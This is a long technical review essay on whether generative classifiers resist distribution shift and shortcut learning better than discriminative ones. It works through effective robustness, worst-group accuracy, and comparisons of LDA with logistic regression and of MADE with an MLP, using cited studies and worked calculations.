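# Does Modelling the Full Data Distribution Make Predictive Models More Robust Out of Distribution?

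## Generative and discriminative models, and how robustness is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph or a diagnosis to a tissue slide. Most classifiers today learn their rule from labelled examples, and the rule often works worse on data from a different source. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrated this with three photographs of cows and a commercial image tagger. For cows on a pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For cows on a beach, its five leading labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of them an animal. For a third picture, also by the water, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

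Three pictures are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues measured the effect using camera traps, which photograph animals as they pass a fixed spot. They trained a network on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new images from those locations and from nine others, where mostly the same animals appear against different backgrounds. The network misclassified 19% of the images from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

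One explanation is that grass and familiar backgrounds were enough to predict most training labels, so the network could do well in training without learning much about what a cow looks like. A model that must also account for the photograph itself, including the animal, might be less able to rely on the background. The question is whether a predictor that models the full distribution of its data, inputs as well as labels, fails less when the data change than one that has learned only to output labels.

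### Discriminative and generative models

A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x. Its training error depends only on the labels it outputs, and it does not need to represent what the inputs look like. Logistic regression and standard image-classification networks are discriminative models.

A generative model assigns probability to the inputs x themselves. It may model p(x) alone, p(x|y) within each class y, or the joint distribution p(x,y). The probability it gives to a particular input (or the probability density, for continuous data) is the likelihood of that input. Naive Bayes is an old example of a generative model. Newer examples include language models that predict text word by word and diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise.

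Bayes' rule turns a model of p(x|y) into a generative classifier. Take the two classes in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, cows photographed on grass and camels photographed on sand:

p(cow|x) = p(x|cow) p(cow) / [ p(x|cow) p(cow) + p(x|camel) p(camel) ]

Suppose that three pictures in ten show cows, and that the model gives some picture four times the likelihood under "cow" that it gives under "camel". Then p(cow|x) = (4 × 0.3) / (4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7), or about 0.63, and the classifier answers "cow". The denominator is p(x), which is the same for both classes, so the answer depends only on a ratio:

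log [ p(cow|x) / p(camel|x) ] = log [ p(x|cow) / p(x|camel) ] + log [ p(cow) / p(camel) ]

A discriminative model learns p(y|x) directly, while a generative classifier computes it from p(x|y) and p(y) using Bayes' rule. With unlimited data and model families that contain the true distribution, both arrive at the same p(y|x) on every input that the training distribution could produce. Any difference in robustness must therefore come from limited data, a wrong model family, the particular solution that training finds, or inputs that the training distribution could never produce.

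Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace generative classification to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936 and attribute its long neglect to the lack of good generative models for complex data. Such models now exist, so its effect on robustness can be tested on photographs and text.

### Three uses of a model of the inputs

People who say that generative modelling makes predictors robust may have any of three quite different systems in mind.

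The model of the inputs can itself be the classifier, as in the cow and camel example. Li and colleagues claim that such classifiers avoid shortcuts because they have to model every feature of the input.

Generative modelling can also serve as pretraining. A developer trains a network on unlabelled data to predict or reconstruct the inputs, then fine-tunes it by continuing training on the labelled task. The final model is discriminative because it outputs p(y|x), and pretraining affects it only through the weights from which fine-tuning started. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) found that pretraining, much of it not generative, helps against some changes in the data but not others.

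The remaining use of p(x) is to flag unfamiliar inputs. If p(x) is very low, the input is presumably unlike anything in training, and the system can decline to answer or refer it to a person. But p(x) drops out of the classifier's decision, so errors in it can go unnoticed in the classifications. If a model underestimates the likelihood of every beach photograph by a factor of a thousand, under both "cow" and "camel", it classifies the photographs as before but flags them all as unfamiliar.

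Evidence for one of these uses is therefore not evidence for another. Even in ordinary classifiers, accuracy and the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs don't always improve together. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared the accuracy of 56 models with how well a range of detection methods, applied to those models, identified unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy and detection rose together among the weaker models, but once accuracy reached the level of the standard baseline, the relation became very slightly negative, with a rank correlation of −0.08.

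### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on fresh data like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on shifted data. The literature has names for several kinds of shift, according to what changes:

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, and p(y|x) does not. A digit recogniser trained on adults' handwriting meets forms filled in by children. Shapes that used to be rare become common, but a given shape still stands for the same digit.
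- Label shift: the frequencies of the labels change, and p(x|y) does not. Influenza is more common in January than in July and causes the same symptoms in both. A generative classifier can keep its p(x|y) here and replace p(y). If nine pictures in ten now show cows, the 0.63 of the earlier example becomes 0.97.
- Subpopulation shift: the groups within the classes change in proportion. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits on which models learn to tell blond hair from other hair. It contains very few blond men, so, as Li and colleagues note, models typically learn to use the feature "man", which fails them on the blond men they do meet.
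- Domain shift: the data come from a new source. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the task is to find tumours, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another, whose staining and imaging differ.

These kinds of shift can overlap. For example, FMoW, a satellite image benchmark, combines a shift across world regions with a shift to later years. The names are also not entirely settled. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in p(y), which is label shift in the list above.

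Separately from these kinds, Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish in-support from out-of-support shifts. A shift is in-support if every input it brings could reasonably have appeared in training, so that only the frequencies change. Their example is a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photographs show 90% of the cats indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. If the proportions are reversed, the classifier will probably do badly, even though its training included both animals in both settings. A shift is out-of-support if it brings inputs that could not reasonably have appeared in training, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs were taken during the day.

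A test set full of pictures of cows on beaches is an in-support shift if the training set contained a few such pictures. If it contained none, the shift is out-of-support, even though the training set included cows and beaches separately. Real shifts usually combine both types. To study them separately, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish original images from shifted ones, then used it to sort the shifted images into those that could pass for originals and those that could not.

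### Core features, spurious features and worst-group accuracy

A core feature, such as a cow's shape, is a property of the input that predicts the label both before and after the shift. A spurious feature, such as grass, predicts the label in training but not after the shift. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* has a formal version. Split the input into two parts, x = (x_c, x_s), such that

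p_train(x_c|y) = p_test(x_c|y) and p_train(x_s|y) ≠ p_test(x_s|y).

Then x_c contains the core features and x_s the spurious ones. Pure noise would also satisfy the equation for x_c, because it has the same distribution in every class and every dataset, so a core feature's distribution must also differ between classes. Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on the particular shift. For example, grass is a good sign of a cow for a farmer whose cameras all overlook pastures.

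A classifier that relies on a shortcut can still have high average accuracy, because the examples on which the shortcut fails may be rare. Researchers therefore usually group the test examples by both label and spurious feature, and report the lowest accuracy of any group, called worst-group accuracy. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses this as its measure of robustness. In CelebA, the four groups are blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women. Suppose a test set of 1,000 portraits includes 20 blond men. A classifier that recognises only 5 of those men, and is right about everyone else, has an average accuracy of 98.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 25%. A drawback of the measure is that someone has to know the spurious feature and label the test examples for it.

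### The accuracy trend and effective robustness

Comparing models' accuracy on the shifted data is the simplest approach when nobody knows which features are spurious, but it does not separate robustness from overall accuracy, as Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Suppose one model scores 80% on the original test set and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but it is hard to call it more robust, because its accuracy falls by 14 points while the first model's falls by 5.

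To separate the two properties, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. The 78 standard models among them, which had no special measure for robustness, all did worse on ImageNetV2, a test set collected later by the same procedure. But their accuracy on the original test set predicted their accuracy on the new one almost perfectly, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) then trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and found the same pattern well beyond ImageNet. The linear fit had an R² of 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested on a later reproduction of it. For 162 models on the satellite images of FMoW, it was 0.984. Nearest-neighbour methods fell on the same line as deep networks. Training a model on less data, or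 for less time, changed both of its accuracies but kept it on the line.

The relation is close to a straight line only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages would soon run into the ceiling. Miller and colleagues therefore plot the probit of each accuracy, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 80% is 0.84, that of 90% is 1.28, and it grows without limit towards 100%. (Taori and colleagues used the logit, which behaves much the same.)

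A small calculation by Miller and colleagues shows how such a line can arise. Let the label be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with mean yμ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), so the probit of its accuracy is the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary, in units of σ. Now let the shift replace μ by αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ by γσ. The probit after the shift is

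(α/γ) × (probit before the shift) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term shrinks roughly as 1/√d, leaving a straight line of slope α/γ that is the same for every θ. This depends on θ carrying no information about Δ. A model that had learned something about the coming shift, for example from pretraining on other data, could lie above the line.

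Effective robustness is the height above that line. If acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(·) now stands for the prediction of the trend fitted to ordinary models, Taori and colleagues define it as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Suppose the trend is probit(shifted) = probit(original) − 0.5. A model with 80% accuracy on the original data has a probit of 0.84. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.34, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 63.4% on the shifted data. If the model reaches 70% there, its effective robustness is 6.6 percentage points.

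| Invented model | Original accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 63.4% | 70.0% | 6.6 points |
| C | 90% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 0 |

Model C has the best score on the shifted data but no effective robustness. It is more accurate on every test set, but only by as much as expected of an ordinary model with 90% in-distribution accuracy. The distinction matters for generative models because a new training method often raises accuracy on all test sets at once, and a paper that reports only the shifted score can present this as robustness. A user choosing between B and C should still take C.

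Effective robustness is not enough by itself, because a change to a model can lift it above the line while lowering its accuracy on both the standard and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues found this in networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but their accuracy on the shifted frames was on average 8.5 points below that of comparable networks without the special training. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and say that a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

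### Where the trend breaks down

Effective robustness is meaningful only where ordinary models form a line, and on some datasets they don't. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also made the linear fit poor (R² of 0.44). Noise with the same covariance as the images largely restored the fit (R² of 0.93), as the Gaussian calculation would suggest.

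Robustness is also hard to compare when models have different training data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images. The researchers therefore proposed predicting accuracy on the shifted test from both baselines at once, which removes much of the apparent robustness. For ImageNet models tested on a reproduction of CIFAR-10, it fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. The same problem can affect any comparison in which the generative model was also trained on more data or different data.

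The trend has also led some researchers to conclude that spurious features are rare in practice, since a model that gained in-distribution accuracy by exploiting them ought to lose accuracy elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched the shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower shifted accuracy. In camera-trap images from a new location, the correlation across models was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. In chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, more than three quarters of the images. Finding some negative correlations is not very surprising, because the search looks for them. But they also checked the subsets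 on models not used in the search, and neither random subsets nor the most often misclassified images showed the reversal. The subsets therefore seem to be real, and averaging over the whole test set hides them.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the leading benchmarks cannot test reliance on spurious features, because their shifts do not make those features harmful. If they are right, a generative model that stays on the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy on such a benchmark may still be avoiding shortcuts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation between the two accuracies negative.

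Worst-group accuracy is no more predictable. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied shifts in which the association between a document's source and its label changes, and found no strong correlation between worst-group accuracy before and after the shift. This evidence is weak because it comes from five training runs that differed only in their random seed, but it is consistent with the scatter on Camelyon17. On datasets like these, in-distribution scores are a poor guide to robustness, so researchers have to measure accuracy directly on the shifted data or in the worst group, over several runs.

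## The argument that modelling every feature prevents shortcuts

A generative classifier has to account for the whole input, so it might seem unable to get by on a shortcut. Li and colleagues give an explicit version of this argument, which rests on four premises:

1. Label-only training learns little more once a shortcut fits most of the training examples.
2. A model of p(x|y) cannot stop there, because it must describe the core features as well.
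3. When it classifies, such a model weights each feature by how consistently the feature goes with the label.
4. The features that go most consistently with the label are the ones that still predict it after a shift.

If all four are true, a developer can get a robust classifier without knowing which features are spurious. Many other remedies require that knowledge.

### Why label-only training can settle on a shortcut

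Standard classifiers minimise the log-loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label of a training example. The margin is negative when the model is wrong. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, whose size is 1/(1 + e^m). The slope is 0.5 for an example on which the model is undecided and 0.007 for one with a margin of 5. If grass alone gives most cow photographs a margin of 5, each of them affects the weights about 75 times less than an undecided example would, even though the cow is still visible. The slope stays steep for photographs of cows on beaches, but there are few of them, and a large network can memorise them individually.

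*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a version of this effect, in which the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated it on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, their network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone separated the classes by a narrow gap. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and neither longer training nor the usual forms of regularisation changed this.

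Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that when the learning of two features is coupled, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's use of the weaker one. Formally, dz₂/d(a₁²) < 0, where a₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ is the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. They point out that starvation isn't always harmful, because ignoring the weaker features can prevent overfitting when the dominant feature is the same in training and test data.

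Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, dispute the explanation but not the effect. They generated data with a core feature equal to the label, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. They multiplied the shortcut's values by 10 to make it easy to learn. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 training examples, a linear model had a training loss of around 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck. The model still scored below 40% on a test set in which the shortcut agreed with the label 10% of the time.

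They attribute this to the kind of solution that gradient descent approaches. When a linear model can separate the classes, training on the log-loss leads towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut's values are ten times larger than those of the core feature, so a weight one tenth the size gives the same margin. Relying on the shortcut alone would misclassify the examples on which it is wrong, but there are only about 100 of them and the model can fit them using noise, which doesn't work for new examples. On test data, the model was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time where it didn't.

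The difference between the two explanations matters because Puli and colleagues removed the shortcut without modelling the inputs. They used losses that fall as the margin grows to some threshold and rise beyond it, which encourages equal margins on all examples. In their linear setting, with fewer features than examples, they prove that a classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the core feature. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is the spurious feature, these losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over two runs. They also helped on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic.

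The first premise is therefore a reasonable description of training on the log-loss, but not of all label-only training.

### The gradient measurements

Li and colleagues used CivilComments to test their account of training, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. At each stage of training, they computed every example's gradient norm, which measures how strongly that example alone would change the model's parameters. They averaged the norms within the majority and minority groups, then divided both averages by the majority average at epoch 5 (the fifth pass through the data), because raw values are not comparable between models.

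In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradient norm soon fell almost to zero, while the minority group's norm started high and eventually decayed too. In the generative classifier, the two groups had very similar norms throughout, and both rose slightly during training.

The results for discriminative classifiers support the first premise, because the majority examples stop contributing to the gradient while the model is still fitting the minority. The results for generative classifiers are weaker evidence for the second premise. Li and colleagues note that the per-example gradient of a generative classifier never goes to zero, since some change of parameters can always make a single example more likely. A large gradient may therefore come from spelling, comment length or anything else the model does not yet describe perfectly. To show that the model was still learning core features,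 the measurement would have to isolate the part of the gradient that comes from those features.

### What a model of p(x|y) has to learn

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say exactly what a generative model's training adds:

log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(y).

The last term depends only on the class frequencies, which training does not change. The generative loss is therefore the label-only loss plus a loss for describing the inputs. The link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" enters through log p(y|x), as in label-only training. The generative model must also describe cow shapes because they occur in the photographs, whether or not it connects them with the right label.

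The connection between the core features and the label contributes very little to the total likelihood. With two equally common classes, knowing the label can shorten the description of an input by at most one bit on average, and describing a photograph or a comment takes far more than one bit. A model could therefore have an excellent likelihood and still link the core features poorly to the label. The model must represent the core features, as the second premise states, but this does not guarantee that it will use them to classify.

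Li and colleagues trained a generative text classifier that reads a label token first and then predicts the comment word by word. They also trained a pseudo-generative version, with the label token moved to the end, which learns p(x) and then p(y|x). This version still had to predict every word, and by the identity above its total loss measures the same joint probability, p(x,y). But its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, no better than the 35.7% of a model trained only to predict the label, while the label-first version reached 61.4%. Modelling every feature was evidently not enough to prevent shortcuts. A likely reason, which the experiment does not test, is that a model that predicts the label last can compute it from a few telltale words. When the label comes first, each word's probability has to depend on it, and the classification adds up these effects across all the words.

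*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason for doubt. Its classifiers based on p(x|y) resisted adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) on images of handwritten digits, but this robustness broke down completely on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the failure to properties that result from maximum-likelihood training. Adversarial inputs are a different problem from shortcuts, so the result counts more against a general claim of robustness than against the argument about shortcuts.

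### Both approaches have the same optimum

The main objection to the argument is that, with unlimited data and correct model families, generative and discriminative classifiers reach the same p(y|x). If that p(y|x) depends on the spurious feature, both classifiers will use it to the same extent.

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the core feature x_c has the distribution N(y, s²), a normal distribution centred on the label with standard deviation s. The spurious feature x_s is also +1 or −1, and agrees with the label 90% of the time in training. Given the label, the two features are independent. Bayes' rule then gives

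log [ p(y=+1|x) / p(y=−1|x) ] = 2x_c/s² + x_s ln 9.

The spurious feature adds or subtracts ln 9, or 2.2, from the log-odds because it is nine times more likely to agree with the label than to disagree. At s = 0.6, a typical core feature of +1 adds 5.6, which is usually but not always enough to outweigh a misleading spurious feature. On a minority example with y = +1 and x_s = −1, the ideal rule is wrong whenever 2x_c/s² is below 2.2, or equivalently when x_c is below 0.40. The probability of this is Φ((0.40 − 1)/0.6), or about 15.7%. A rule that ignored the spurious feature would be wrong only when x_c was below zero, which happens 4.8% of the time.

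However, the ideal rule does better on data like the training data. It errs on only 1.0% of majority examples, so its overall error is 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for the rule that uses only the core feature. A generative classifier that learned this distribution perfectly would follow the ideal rule, so it would make more than three times as many errors on minority examples as the core-feature rule.

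At s = 0.15, a typical core feature adds about 89 to the log-odds, so the 2.2 from the spurious feature hardly matters. Each rule misclassifies fewer than one in a billion minority examples.

The calculation also shows that the last two premises are incomplete. Bayes' rule weights features by their consistency, but so does the ideal discriminative model. At s = 0.6, the core feature alone is right 95.2% of the time, against 90% for the spurious feature, yet the ideal rule still uses both because the spurious feature adds some information. To prevent the shortcut, the core feature must be consistent enough to make the spurious feature nearly redundant, not just more consistent than it.

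A core feature is one that still predicts the label after the shift. It may do so only moderately well, so it need not be more consistent than the spurious feature, although Li and colleagues expect it to be "by definition". At s = 1, the core feature alone is right 84% of the time, less often than the spurious feature. The ideal rule then misclassifies 54% of minority examples.

Puli and colleagues focus on tasks in which the core feature completely determines the label, as hair colour does in CelebA. The ideal p(y|x) then ignores the shortcut, so both generative classifiers and label-only training would be robust if they reached it. A generative classifier can still do better on these tasks in practice, but only by coming closer to that ideal than label-only training does.

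### Linear discriminant analysis against logistic regression

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on data like those in the example, except that the spurious feature takes the values +B and −B, where B controls how prominent it is, and about a thousand more features are pure noise. In the main experiment the core feature has s = 0.15, so a classifier could classify almost every case correctly from that feature alone.

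Their discriminative model is logistic regression without regularisation, which approaches the max-margin solution on such data. Their generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It describes each class by a Gaussian with its own mean, μ₊ or μ₋, and a covariance matrix Σ that both classes share. With equally common classes, it classifies by the sign of a weighted sum of the features (after centring them between the two means), with weights

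w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Both classifiers are therefore linear and differ only in how they obtain their weights. In *Generative Models for Classification*, Sanghavi (2025) makes this comparison and notes that LDA may perform worse if the true p(x|y) is far from Gaussian.

The two methods had similar in-distribution accuracy, averaged over 25 random seeds, but LDA did much better on the minority. Even with 16 training examples, LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature, whereas logistic regression relied on that feature until it had thousands of examples. Logistic regression also put more weight on the noise and reached good in-distribution accuracy only by using the spurious feature.

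When Li and colleagues raised s from 0.15 to 0.6, the result reversed, and LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression both in-distribution and on the minority. They suggest that a generative classifier gives less weight to any feature not consistently related to the label. This would help when that feature is spurious but hurt when it is the core feature.

Another explanation is that LDA is misspecified, meaning its model family does not contain the true distribution. Within each class the spurious feature takes only two values, but LDA models it with a single bell curve. With unlimited data, the curve for the class y = +1 has mean 0.8B and variance B² − (0.8B)² = 0.36B². The class means differ by 1.6B, so a spurious feature of +B contributes 1.6B × B / 0.36B² = 4.4 to LDA's log-odds, twice the correct 2.2. Logistic regression does not have this problem because the true log-odds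 are linear in the features, so its model family contains them. The table gives the resulting error rates on minority examples.

| Noise in the core feature (s) | Core feature only | Ideal rule, also the limit of logistic regression | Limit of LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.3 | below 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 4.8% | 15.7% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 54% | 89% |

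At s = 0.15, the wrong description of the spurious feature adds almost no error, because the core feature dominates anyway. At s = 0.6, LDA makes more than twice as many minority errors as the ideal rule. These results are limits, not predictions for the sample sizes Li and colleagues used, but they have the same direction as the reversal. They also fit the classical result, which Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generative or Discriminative?*, that in simple linear settings generative classifiers need fewer examples but level off at a higher error.

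LDA is also a questionable representative of generative modelling. When there are more examples than features and the classes are balanced, it classifies exactly as ordinary least squares does when fitted to labels coded as +1 and −1. Where LDA uses Σ, least squares uses the total covariance of the features, which is Σ plus a multiple of (μ₊ − μ₋)(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ. The extra term changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. Least squares is a label-only method, and its loss, (1 − m)², falls until the margin reaches 1 and rises beyond it, which is the property of the losses that Puli and colleagues recommend. So at the larger sample sizes, LDA's advantage over logistic regression could just as well be the advantage of one label-only loss over another. This equivalence does not cover the results with 16 examples, where Σ has no inverse and LDA needs a substitute for it.

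To find out when each method wins, Li and colleagues varied B and the variance of the noise features, keeping 32 training examples and 1,024 features. They call the resulting maps generalisation phase diagrams:

- Where the noise variance is high, LDA usually does better both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, because logistic regression overfits the noise.
- Where it is low, logistic regression does better on both.
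- In between, if the spurious feature is strong enough, logistic regression does better in-distribution and LDA does better out-of-distribution.
- The opposite combination is very rare.

As s increases, LDA relies more on the spurious and noise features. A large B hurts logistic regression because the max-margin solution relies more on features with large values. This affects LDA less because dividing by the variance cancels a feature's scale, at least when Σ can be inverted.

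Li and colleagues place their five real benchmarks on this map. For example, they put Waterbirds in the region where the generative classifier wins on both tests, and CelebA where each method wins one. They chose these positions from the classifiers' results, because there is no obvious way to measure B or the noise variance in a photograph. The map therefore describes those results but did not predict them.

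### Neural networks of matched size

In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) object to the comparison of LDA with logistic regression. LDA computes its weights directly from a formula, while logistic regression adjusts its weights step by step and may end up with poor ones. Differences in their results could therefore come from how the models are fitted rather than from their objectives.

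They compared two neural networks instead. The discriminative one is an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 17,410 parameters. The generative one, a MADE with 18,440 parameters, models p(x|y) by predicting each feature from the label and the features before it:

p(x|y) = p(x₁|y) × p(x₂|x₁, y) × p(x₃|x₁, x₂, y) × …

The generative network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for each feature. Both networks have two hidden layers of 128 units. Kasa and colleagues trained both by gradient descent with the same settings and stopped when accuracy on held-out data no longer improved. The data again have a core feature, a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and noise features, of which the main configuration has only two. The spurious feature now varies a little around its two central values.

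The generative model, MADE, did worse than the MLP. MADE learned a curved decision boundary that favoured the majority and failed on the shifted test, while the MLP learned a nearly straight one that followed the core feature. The MLP had higher overall and worst-group accuracy with small, medium and large training sets. Adding up to 64 noise features brought MADE close to chance but reduced the MLP's accuracy only slightly. Making the core feature more reliable helped the MLP but hardly affected MADE. The pattern was the same with two transformers, one discriminative and one that predicted the features in sequence.

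Kasa and colleagues explain that a generative model learns the spurious correlation as part of p(x|y), so it assigns a low likelihood to examples that break the correlation and misclassifies them. This explanation is incomplete because classification depends on the ratio of the likelihoods under the two classes. In a correct model, a misleading spurious feature changes that ratio by a factor of nine, which a reliable core feature can easily outweigh.

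### Why the two studies disagree

The two groups also get opposite results on real comments, but the artificial data are better for finding the cause because their true distribution is known.

MADE is misspecified in the same way as LDA. Its output for the spurious feature is a single Gaussian, but the true distribution has two peaks. If the peaks are narrow, MADE's best fit would again count the spurious feature at about 4.4 instead of 2.2. Unlike the MLP, MADE cannot represent the correct rule, even when the two models have the same number of parameters. This limitation probably accounts for some of MADE's errors on the minority.

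This fault alone cannot explain the disagreement, because LDA shares it and did well at s = 0.15. Two findings also do not fit the explanation. The best Gaussian fit has the same variances in both classes, which makes its decision boundary straight, but MADE's was curved. That fit would also give the core feature more weight as the feature became more reliable, which should have improved MADE's accuracy. The trained networks seem to have been some way from the best fit their model family allowed. This is an inference from the reported behaviour, since Kasa and colleagues do not compare MADE's likelihood with the best achievable one.

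Noise had opposite effects in the two studies. In the phase diagrams, stronger noise favours the generative classifier, whereas additional noise features made MADE perform much worse. The ratio of features to examples may explain the difference. With 32 examples and 1,024 features, a discriminative model can fit every label using noise alone. Kasa and colleagues used at most 66 features, which gave the MLP less noise to fit. MADE had to learn that each noise feature was unrelated to the label and to every earlier feature, and any error in this adds a random amount to the log-odds. With 64 noise features, MADE had 42,372 parameters and the MLP had 25,346, so a shortage of parameters does not explain MADE's result. But MADE was already worse with two noise features, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

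That leaves the fitting procedure. Kasa and colleagues are right that LDA's formula finds the best fit to the training set in one step. They also say that LDA has an advantage where the data match its Gaussian assumptions exactly, but the spurious feature in Li and colleagues' data takes only two values, which violates those assumptions and works against LDA. MADE had to approach its best fit by gradient descent, and using held-out accuracy to decide when to stop may have made this harder. The MLP's training directly improves something close to accuracy, whereas MADE's training improves the likelihood and raises accuracy only as a by-product. Because a model that follows the shortcut already reaches 90% held-out accuracy, training may have ended before MADE had learned the distribution well.

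On this reading, also an inference, LDA did well because it was easy to fit and the core feature was very reliable, while MADE was misspecified in the same way and also fit poorly. Two further experiments could test this. One would fit LDA's Gaussian model by gradient descent. The other would give MADE outputs with two peaks and stop its training based on held-out likelihood. If MADE still performed worse than the MLP after both changes, the generative objective itself would be the more likely cause.

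## When the distribution of inputs carries information about the label

The generative models in the two studies of artificial data differed in how easily they could fit the data and in how good their best fit was. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) analysed both properties for a pair of simple classifiers. Later theorists have studied what knowing p(x) or p(x|y) adds when the distribution changes.

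### Speed against final accuracy

The generative member of the pair is naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class:

p(x|y) = p(x₁|y) × p(x₂|y) × … × p(x_d|y),

where d is the number of features. If each feature is either present or absent, training consists of counting how often it occurs in each class. The discriminative member is logistic regression. Like LDA and logistic regression, the two differ only in how they choose the weights of a weighted sum.

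With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. Both produce a weighted sum, and logistic regression approaches the lowest error that any weighted sum can achieve. Naive Bayes reaches the same error if the features are independent within each class, but it may level off at a higher error if they are not.

With limited data, naive Bayes can be more accurate than logistic regression. To come close to the accuracy it would reach with unlimited data, logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to the number of features, d, whereas naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log d. This is because naive Bayes estimates each probability separately, and the chance that a single estimate misses by more than 0.1 shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. By a standard bound, if the number of features doubles, about 35 more examples of each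 class are enough to keep the same guarantee that every estimate is within 0.1.

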